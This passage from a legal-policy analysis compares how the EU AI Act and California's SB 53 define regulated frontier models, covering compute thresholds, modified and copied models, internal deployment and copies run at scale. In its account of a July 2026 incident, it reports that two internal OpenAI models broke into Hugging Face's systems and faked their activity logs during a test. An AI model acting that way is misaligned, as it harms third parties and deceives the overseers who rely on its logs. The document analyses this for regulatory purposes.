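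The other proposals would bring the legal total closer to what a model can do. Under the proposal on reuse, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations with the help of an existing model could have an adjusted total of up to 3 × 10^25. But the adjustments would remove much of compute's appeal to lawmakers. At present a developer can calculate the total from its own records. To adjust it for reuse, the developer would have to estimate how much compute a technique had saved, and a figure of "up to" ten times leaves that estimate open to dispute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments not designed for this purpose, and call for more research. Until better measurements exist, the figures seem more useful for helping a regulator decide which models below the threshold to examine than as part of a legal formula.

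The working group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 also recommended combining training compute with other measures for most purposes. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, compared thresholds based on the developer, the cost of development, the model's measured abilities and its impact after release. The group considered compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures. It found thresholds based on measured abilities and impact promising, but noted practical problems with them. For its heavier duties, SB 53 combines compute with the developer's revenue, although the group had generally advised against thresholds based on the developer's size.

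### How each threshold can change

In the EU, the Commission can change the figure without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a kind of regulation it issues itself under powers granted by the AI Act. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as possible reasons. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the new figure takes effect.

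The Act sets no timetable for adjusting the threshold and, as Ansari points out, no formula for doing so automatically. The two reasons it gives for an adjustment may call for opposite changes. More efficient hardware makes larger training runs affordable, which is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms let a smaller run produce the same abilities, which is a reason to lower it. The Commission has to decide which effect matters more, and if it finds that compute alone isn't enough, it can add benchmarks and other indicators by the same procedure.

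California's process is slower. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that cover models and developers actually at the frontier. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These three considerations favour a simple compute figure over a more accurate but more complicated test.

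The department can only recommend changes. The Legislature has to pass a bill, and the governor has to sign it, to change the figure of 10^26. This gives elected politicians the final say, but the definition could stay the same for years because nobody finds the time to update it.

### The dispute over the EU's figure

Pressure to change the EU threshold began before the rules could be enforced. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. One proposal that Ansari cites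 would raise the threshold to 10^26, with periodic reviews.

Epoch's list gives some idea of what a tenfold increase in the threshold would have done in mid-2025. Of the 33 models, 23 had estimates below 10^26, so the presumption would no longer have applied to them. Two had estimates above 10^26, and eight had no estimate. Those 23 included both models from Mistral, a French company and the only EU developer on the list, so the change would have given France some of the relief it wanted.

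But the same change might have removed GPT-5, which was among the best models in the world when OpenAI released it in August 2025. This is the strongest reason to be cautious about simply raising the threshold. A higher threshold removes old and middling models from the tier, but it also removes capable new models trained with less compute. The Commission could designate those individually, but that would replace a simple rule with case-by-case work for a small team of officials. Keeping the threshold low and excusing weak models on request puts more of the work on providers, who know more about their models.

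In early 2026, the Commission seemed ready to review the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, listed the review among the year's priorities. The Commission had given lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. If these are the criteria for designating models, the Commission was planning to review the threshold before the criteria, which are the main alternative to it.

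By April the European Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. He described the difficulty of keeping the rules up to date without making them unpredictable. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so frequent changes to the threshold would make it harder for them to know which duties will apply when a model is ready.

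The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act kept the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission began enforcing the rules with that threshold in August. *Beyond Training* listed it as in force in September, and the Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act to change it since.

A similar argument has since begun in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation on AI safety. Sacks then warned on 30 November 2026, according to EconoTimes, that a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage.

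## When is a copy or a modified version still the same regulated model?

An exact copy of a model has the same legal status as the original under both the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and making one creates no new duty. In the EU, a later version by the same developer is still the same model. California requires a new report if the developer has "substantially modified" the model. A company that further trains someone else's model rarely takes on model-level duties, because they apply only if it uses a great deal of compute.

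| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Same model | Same model |
| Later version by the same developer | Same model, and the new training adds to its total | New training adds to the total, and a substantial modification requires a new report |
| Version trained further by another company | That company becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | That company is probably covered only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself |
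| Smaller model distilled from the first | Usually a separate model with its own total | Usually a separate model with its own total |

Software can change gradually, so any rule for when one model becomes another is partly arbitrary. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, found no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one.

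### Later versions by the same developer

The European Commission treats a model's "lifecycle" as starting with its large pre-training run, not with the smaller experimental runs before it. Anything the provider later does to the model, or pays someone else to do, is part of the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. The Commission took this broad view because developers merge, compress and distil their models in ways that make it hard to separate one from the next.

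Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, releases it in March, and releases a version with better coding skills in September. If both come from the same pre-training run, EU law treats them as one model, even if the developer sells them under different names. The developer must update its documentation and continue to assess the model's risks, but it doesn't have to submit a new notification.

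According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, only the final version makes clear that a provider's further training of its own model never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

The lifecycle rule also helps providers of older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and this later deadline covers each model's entire lifecycle. A much-improved version released in late 2026 could therefore also have until then if it came from the same pre-training run as a model released in early 2025. A version from a new run would have to comply immediately.

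### The one-third rule

The lifecycle rule covers only the original provider's work. The AI Act recognises that other companies may turn a model into a new one by modifying it, but it doesn't specify when this happens. The Commission's answer is that a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original provider who trains the model further, becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it uses compute:

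compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

Anyone who modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 10^25 operations. That much computing costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices.

The test is relative because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same amount of text. Models A and B from the earlier table have 70 billion and 400 billion parameters, and were each trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the short formula, a modifier that retrains all the weights of either model meets the test and becomes a provider after about 5 trillion more tokens. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would have let a modifier train the small model on far more tokens than the large one before becoming a provider.

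A modifier often can't find out how much compute the original model took. If it can't reasonably estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- For a systemic-risk model, the test is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

These substitutes can be much stricter than the main test. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just below the systemic-risk tier. A modifier that knows this figure can use up to 3 × 10^24 operations before it becomes a provider. A modifier that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it can use only about a ninetieth as many. An original provider that keeps its compute secret may therefore create legal duties for its customers.

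### Modifications the rule misses

Few companies that modify existing models currently do enough further training to count as providers themselves. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, so most developers can build on existing models without much paperwork. The Commission expects the number of such companies to grow as they use more compute for modifications.

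The main objection to the one-third compute threshold is that a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions that fine-tuned open-weight models with modest data sets and far less than a third of the original compute, and quickly changed their capabilities materially. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, but a modifier that relied on the published figure would have good reason to complain.

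The rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which would put the model in the stricter tier if the original provider had done all the training. But the addition is less than a third of the original, so the modifier doesn't become a provider, and the original provider isn't responsible for another company's training run. This can happen with any model that took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. To close this gap, the Commission would have to find the change significant anyway or designate the model.

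Several modifications in a row can add more than a third of the original model's training compute, even if each one stays below a third of the compute already used. Suppose one company adds 9 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^25, and another company adds the same amount to the result. Each addition is below a third, but together they equal 60 percent of the original compute. The guidelines don't explain whether such additions should be combined.

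### Measuring behaviour instead

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered comparing what the original and altered models do, and using compute only as an easier substitute. They favoured comparing capability profiles, which score a model in four broad areas of ability. The difference between two models is the sum of the differences between their scores in each area.

Suppose the original model scores 3, 3, 2 and 4. One company's training raises the first score by 1, then another's raises the second by 1. The distance from the original is now 2, so this method detects gradual change by several companies. A method that used only the largest single difference would still give 1.

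They also described a finer test, which gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and compares the probability each assigns to every answer:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the agreement two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If that is 0.6 and the observed agreement is 0.9, the similarity is 0.75. A score of 1 means the models always choose the same answer with complete confidence. This test is good at finding narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on the questions.

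Neither test fully solves the problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues left the cut-off to policymakers and noted that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. For example, fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests without adding to its knowledge of weapons. The one-third rule would usually miss this change too, because such fine-tuning takes little compute.

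### What the modifier has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider must provide technical documentation only for its modification, and its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the tier's duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

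Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, which can make it unclear who has modified the model. The Commission decides these cases individually and considers control of the weights an important factor. A large fine-tuning job ordered by a customer could therefore count as the original provider's work, and its compute would then be added to the original model's total.

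### Downloads, APIs and products

The way a developer releases a model usually doesn't change who its provider is. If a developer uploads the weights to a public repository, the developer is the provider, not the company that runs the repository. The developer is also the provider if it offers access through an API, installs the model on a customer's computers or builds the model into its own chatbot.

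A company that builds a product on someone else's model is normally responsible for the product, while the original developer remains responsible for the model. The developer keeps that responsibility even if it supplied the model outside the EU and only the product is sold in the EU. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, the company that brings the product into the EU becomes the model's provider, even though it did not train the model. If several companies did this with the same model, the guidelines' wording suggests that each could become a provider.

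The separate rules for high-risk products use a different test for change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper written with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a recruitment tool whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. If the vendor didn't plan for this in its original assessment, the replacement could be a "substantial modification" of the tool and require a new assessment. The tool's legal status could therefore change even if the newer version counts as the same model. CERRE also notes that a company can become the provider of a high-risk product by using a general-purpose chatbot system to filter job applicants, with no technical change to the model.

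### What open-source release doesn't excuse

A provider that releases a model as open source is exempt from the documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because the weights show little about that data.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires companies to get separate permission once they have a certain number of users. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would put public safety at significant risk.

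### Distilled models

In the EU, a distilled model with its own weights and its own pre-training run is most naturally treated as a separate model, and its parent's training doesn't count towards its total. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens of public text generated by a larger model would take about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. The smaller model would be a general-purpose model but far below the systemic-risk threshold, even if its parent is well above it.

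If the developer instead makes the small model by cutting parts out of the large one and training what remains, the Commission counts the compute that produced the original weights, because the small model starts from them. If the same provider made both models, the small one also seems to belong to the original model's lifecycle. The developers of two small models with similar abilities could therefore have different duties because they made the models differently.

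The guidelines leave some doubt about whether a smaller model that a provider distils from its own larger one counts as a separate model. They list distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries unclear, which could mean that the smaller model belongs to the larger one's lifecycle. But the smaller model would then share the larger one's status, and leaving the larger one's compute out of its total would serve little purpose.

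California's law doesn't mention distillation. A small model with its own weights would probably count as a frontier model only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations. If it used fewer, its developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it. The law encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models.

### Later training in California

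California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) includes in a model's training-compute total any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a model and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model.

SB 53 is less clear about later training done by another company. If the original run counts toward the total, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is still a frontier model after another company briefly fine-tunes it. But a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The most natural reading is that the company doing the fine-tuning has no duties under SB 53 unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

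For an original model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the EU and California tests give the same result, because a third of that figure is 10^26. The EU's threshold for modifications is lower than California's if the original model is smaller, and higher if it is larger.

The original developer may still have some responsibility for what others do with its model. SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risks from deployment. A large developer that publishes its weights should therefore consider how others might alter them. It must also report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", but the law doesn't specify whether a version that someone else has modified still counts as the developer's.

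Under SB 53, a developer that releases a "substantially modified version" of its own frontier model must publish a new transparency report, but the law doesn't define the term. Each large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a report. One company might use a compute figure and another an increase in test scores. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they have to interpret the term themselves. Anthropic's earlier proposal for transparency rules similarly called for updates when developers substantially modify their models.

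California's approach is more flexible than the EU's one-third rule. A developer could decide that a small amount of training in hacking techniques is a substantial modification, even though it adds less than 1 percent to the model's compute. But developers have a reason to define the term narrowly, since a broad definition means more reports.

### Exact copies

An exact copy of a model has the same status as the original, because copying a file of weights involves no training. If a developer runs 10,000 copies of model B, the model's training compute remains 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The developer doesn't have to notify the Commission or write a risk report for each copy, and it can't cross California's threshold by running more of them.

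The EU defines "placing on the market" as the first time a provider makes a model available in the Union, so supplying more copies doesn't place the model on the market again. A cloud company that hosts an exact copy of an open-weight model normally isn't its provider, because it didn't develop the model.

Many technical changes leave a copy the same for these purposes. Pacchiardi and colleagues list changing the file format, moving to different chips and using faster calculations that give identical results. They also consider the model unchanged when someone gives it better prompts or tools, or makes several copies work together, although the resulting system may be much more capable. Storing the weights at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, can change its behaviour. But it takes little or no training compute, so a company that does this to another company's model would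 fall far short of the one-third test.

Copies can also diverge if they continue to learn. A chatbot that remembers facts about a user doesn't change its model, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues, because the stored facts only change the text the model receives. But a copy on someone's laptop that adjusts its weights to the owner's habits becomes a different version. The changes to one such copy would be too small to matter legally, but the changes to many could matter if a developer combined them. Suppose 10,000 copies of model A each used 10^21 operations to learn from their work, and the developer merged their weights. The Commission counts the training behind all merged weights, so the copies would add 10^25 operations and put the merged model in the systemic-risk tier.

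California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, defined a category called "covered model derivative". In the text archived by AGORA, the first item in the definition is "An unmodified copy of a covered model." The category also included copies combined with other software, copies changed after training by means other than fine-tuning, and some fine-tuned copies.

The fine-tuning part of the definition of a derivative seems to contain a drafting error. It covered a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded cheaper fine-tunes, although they might have qualified as copies combined with other software.

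SB 1047 extended the developer's duties to what copies of a model did, but didn't require a separate safety protocol for each copy. Before using or releasing a model, the developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm, and that people could trace harmful actions to the model or derivative responsible, as far as reasonably possible. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a derivative acting on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no equivalent category and mentions copying only in its definition of "deploy".

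## Do the duties apply to models used only inside the company that built them?

California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use but requires little of developers. Large frontier developers must plan for the catastrophic risks of using their own models and send confidential summaries to the state. The EU AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model for its own work without offering it to outsiders. If the developer later releases the model in the EU, the Act's duties cover the period from the start of training onward. It is an open question whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

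An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested both laws. Two models that the company was testing internally gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident.

### Why internal use matters

A developer can use a new model internally as soon as training ends, and it already has the chips to run it. Model B from the earlier table has 400 billion parameters and needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to process one token. A cluster like Meta's, with 16,384 chips running at a tenth of their top speed, could generate about 2 million tokens a second with it, enough for some 40,000 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second. These agents could write code, run experiments or help train the next model before any customer has access to model B.

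*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. A developer may also keep a model to itself permanently. Researchers commonly assume that a company's most capable model at any time is an internal one. They worry most about developers using such models to design the next ones, because capabilities could then grow faster than people can check them.

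### What the EU Act provides

Under Article 2(1), the AI Act applies when a provider places an AI system on the market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. On an ordinary reading, a company that runs a model on its own servers for its own staff hasn't placed it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point.

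Recital 97 contains support for both sides. The duties for models begin once a model is on the market, but a model also counts as on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts a provider's use of its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect people's rights. However, systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

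A model that only summarises staff meetings would probably qualify for the exemption, but one that screens job applicants would not, because it affects their rights. A model that writes code for the company's next commercial model is harder to classify. It isn't essential to that product if the engineers could easily manage without it, but that argument gets weaker as developers hand more of their research to AI.

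### Models that the developer releases later

The European Commission's guidelines also bring much internal use under the Act, because they treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run. A provider of a systemic-risk model therefore has to assess and reduce risks throughout development, with more thorough checks before key decisions. Pistillo points out that companies that signed the Code of Practice may continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

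He treats purely internal models as a separate question. The guidelines explain how early the duties begin for a model the Act covers, but they don't establish that the Act covers a model its developer never releases. A developer could notify the Commission of a large training run in March, use the model internally all summer and cancel the release in September. The Commission would know the model existed, but the developer could argue that its duties never took effect because the model never reached the market.

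The lifecycle rule does cover internal versions of a released model. If a developer sells one version and keeps a stronger one from the same pre-training run for its staff, the Commission treats both as a single model, so the risk assessment has to include the stronger version. Under the Code, the provider's model report must describe the versions in use, how their risks and safeguards differ, and how the provider has used the model, including to develop or test other models. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market, which may be after months of internal use.

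### Pistillo's reading and the case against it

Pistillo, who works at the AI testing group Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers internal deployment in general, with narrow exceptions. He begins with systems and finds four possible routes in Article 2(1):

- A developer puts a system into service when it makes the system available for its own use in the Union.
- "Placing on the market" could include use within the developer's own business, since other EU product laws define commercial activity broadly.
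- A company or office in the EU that uses a system under its own authority is a "deployer", wherever the developer built the system.
- The Act also applies to companies outside the EU when people in the Union use their system's output. Staff in a European office might, for example, use research results that an internal system produced in the United States.

He concedes that the argument about "placing on the market" strains the natural meaning of the phrase and would make it mean almost the same as "putting into service".

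Pistillo relies on Recital 97 to extend the argument from systems to models. A model needs tools, permissions and access to computers to do research, and those additions make it a system. Under the recital, the model counts as being on the market once the developer puts that system into service, so the duties for models apply. He adds that the opposite result would make little sense, because the Act would cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most capable model.

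The main exception on this reading is Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to study how deception arises, but not one that makes chips run more efficiently for the next training run.

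He admits the analogy has limits. The particle collider at CERN is used for pure science on an enormous scale, and a scientific result may later be used in a product. But a general-purpose model that also serves customers or the personnel department clearly has more than one purpose, so the exception wouldn't cover it.

The contrary reading starts from Article 2(1), where legislators included "putting into service" for systems but not for models. A court could well treat that omission as deliberate. Pistillo's answer relies on a recital, which can help interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo himself invokes this rule against a line in Recital 109 that would widen the exception for science. He also discusses the exemption for purely internal processes only in a footnote, although it comes from the same recital as his main argument.

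His reading is strongest for a systemic-risk model that staff in an EU office use every day, since under Recital 97 such models should always be covered. It is much weaker for a model that an American company runs only in the United States, because all four routes require some link to the EU. This limit is serious because many leading developers are American.

### What California learns about internal use

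SB 53 avoids this uncertainty by explicitly covering internal use. A large frontier developer's safety framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The developer sends confidential summaries, normally every quarter, to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the portal described in the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

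The state may learn little from these summaries. The law requires a summary of "any assessment" but doesn't prescribe how to do the assessment, so a developer that tests superficially can send a superficial summary. The developer doesn't have to disclose how many copies of the model it runs, how much inference compute they use, what work they do or which computers they can reach. It also doesn't have to cover risks below the catastrophic level.

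Under this schedule, a developer could also send its summary on 1 April, start using a new model on 2 April, and run it for three months before the next summary is due. The developer doesn't need the Office's approval first, and SB 53 gives the Office no power to stop the use. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send summaries, however many copies of a model they run.

### The July 2026 incident under SB 53

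Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The table compares the incident with the four events reportable under SB 53, on the assumption that both models were frontier models.

| Reportable event | What happened in July | Condition met? |
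|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, causing death or injury | The models entered another company's systems, with no known injuries | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The models carried out a cyberattack, but the known harm was far below the catastrophic level | No |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI's models acted outside its control, with no known injuries | No |
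| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents faked parts of their activity logs during a cybersecurity test | Open to argument |

The incident did too little harm to meet the first three tests. The models' behaviour matches part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But the definition also requires mass casualties or enormous financial damage.

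The fourth event requires no injury, so it is the most plausible basis for a duty to report. Mission Local attributes the finding about the logs to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Faking logs looks like deception of the developer if the purpose was to avoid the developer's monitoring. The exception for tests does not clearly apply, because it covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

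The remaining condition is that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that a break-in with limited damage is no evidence that its models might kill dozens of people. A critic could reply that if a model attacks another company and hides this from its developer, it is much more likely to cause a disaster. SB 53 provides no method for measuring the increase.

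Snow's conclusion is sound for the first three events and debatable for the fourth. He also spoke before METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published their report in late August. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, is more cautious. Her page on the *ASSURE Act* (2026), a bill she introduced in December, says it is unclear whether the incident met the threshold.

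Under the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, an incident report has to state whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model, so legislators clearly expected reports about internal models. The events were therefore not exempt merely because OpenAI's models were internal, and the company would have had to report them if someone had died.

Attorney General Rob Bonta could still seek a penalty under SB 53 if OpenAI broke a promise in its safety framework about internal use, even though the incident wasn't reportable. He has announced an investigation into the hack. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered it. That is plausible, because the bill counted a model acting on its own as a safety incident even if it caused no injury, provided the behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

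### The same incident under EU law

Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a blog post, and the AI Office later asked OpenAI questions, but neither establishes whether the Act applied.

The answer may differ for the two models. Stan reported that one was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, its internal testing was part of the lifecycle of a covered model, and OpenAI had to report a serious incident involving the model. OpenAI could rely on Article 2(8) for a model it hadn't yet released or put to use, because that article exempts testing before that point. Even Pistillo's broad reading is compatible with this exemption, because he distinguishes work on a model before deployment from work the model does afterwards.

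Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the models did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an unplanned break-in doesn't fit that definition well. A company could also contest a fine because the hack happened in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August.

### Proposals to change SB 53

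On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that might get past another organisation's security and put its confidential data at risk. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

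The new definition of an incident would probably matter more than the extension to earlier stages. SB 53 already covers incidents involving a fully trained frontier model that is being tested internally, but generally only if the harm is severe. Extending the law to training would mainly matter for unfinished models. For example, a developer a quarter of the way through a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, but its model has used only 5 × 10^25 operations and may not yet count as a frontier model.

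OpenAI's wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack. It would not cover a model that broke through security only inside its developer's network, since no third party would be involved. It also might not cover an attack that disrupted a website without exposing confidential data.

The Legislature has not yet changed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concluded that California still needed to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also said the state should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which companies would probably use internally first.

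Bauer-Kahan introduced her bill, AB 1, on 7 December. It would require incidents like those of summer 2026 to be reported within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

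AB 1 would also define a large frontier developer by its spending, with a threshold of $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A well-funded start-up with no revenue has only the lighter duties today, but under AB 1 it could have the heavier ones while its model is still used only internally.

On the same day, California lawmakers announced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Depending on how the bills define self-improvement, the moratorium could prohibit some internal uses that SB 53 only requires developers to assess.

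## What do duties on a model control once it runs in many copies?

Duties on a model mainly control what its copies have in common. Copies of the same weights have the same abilities, safety training and flaws, so a developer that evaluates one copy learns something about them all. What the copies do depends on who runs them, how many there are, which tools they have and how they work together. Neither the EU nor California sets a threshold or limit for any of these factors, though EU law requires providers of systemic-risk models to consider some of them when assessing a model's risks. California's law concentrates on single disasters, so it may miss harm that many copies cause a little at a time.

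### What the copies share

A company that runs 1,000 copies of a model can test just one, because they all have the same weights. Likewise, if a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, every copy of the new weights has that training. The duties for systemic-risk models apply whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside a product, according to *Recital 114*, part of the AI Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

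Copies of a model also share its flaws. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats the model's safety training can usually use it on every copy, whereas a con artist would have to fool each of 1,000 engineers separately. But the developer needs to work out the correction only once.

A test result is equally valid for one copy of a model and for 10,000, but a failure rate that is tolerable for one copy may not be tolerable for 10,000. If a developer gives a model 10,000 test tasks and sees no dangerous failure, the result rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At 3 in 10,000, a single copy doing 20 tasks a day would fail about once every five and a half months, while 10,000 copies would produce about 60 failures a day.

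### Who runs the copies

The table shows how five duties apply in three situations. It assumes a systemic-risk model whose provider has signed the EU's Code of Practice, because California's law requires less on almost every point and gives no one the power to order a model's withdrawal.

| Duty | The developer hosts the copies | A customer hosts them under licence | The weights are public or stolen |
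|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Results apply to every copy, and the developer can test the actual tools and instructions | Results apply, but the developer may not know which tools the customer adds | Results apply until someone retrains the weights or adds new tools |
| Mitigate | Safety training, filters, monitoring and limits on use | Safety training comes with the weights, but other safeguards depend on the customer | Only the safety training remains, and users can train it away |
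| Secure | The developer controls access | The developer keeps the duty but relies on the customer's security | The duty ends if the developer publishes the weights; after a theft, it can't protect the stolen file |
| Report incidents | The developer has its own logs | The developer relies on the customer for information | The developer has to learn of incidents from the news, the police or researchers |
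| Withdraw | The developer can switch off every copy | The customer has to switch them off | The developer can stop offering downloads, but existing copies keep running |

The duties work best when the developer hosts the copies. If the developer discovers a dangerous prompt, it can add a filter the same day and check its logs for anyone who has already used the prompt. The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires a provider that runs products on its own model to monitor the model inside those products.

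When a customer hosts the copies, the developer has the same duties but less information. The Code requires the developer to test the model under conditions that match its expected use, including tools, but only for uses the developer plans or knows about. A bank that connects 500 copies to its payment system may not have told the developer. The developer must inform customers of any direct channels for reporting serious incidents, and it can include terms on monitoring and updates in the licence. Its control over the copies then depends on the contract and on whether the customer is willing to follow it.

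Most of the control over an open-weight model has to come before release. The Code requires safeguards that suit how the developer distributes the model and can withstand attempts to remove them, such as fine-tuning. One possible safeguard it lists is delaying publication of the weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't correct a mistake in every copy, so wrongly deciding to publish them does much more harm than wrongly deciding to offer an API.

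In *Beyond Training*, Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting what models do after training. Commercial technology for 15 of them is already in use, but he judged them dependable only when whoever runs the model cooperates and its users have limited technical skill. He found none adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls inside the model. Controls on the platform around it may survive fine-tuning, but they don't restrict a thief who has copied the weights and can run the model elsewhere.

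### How many copies the training hardware can run

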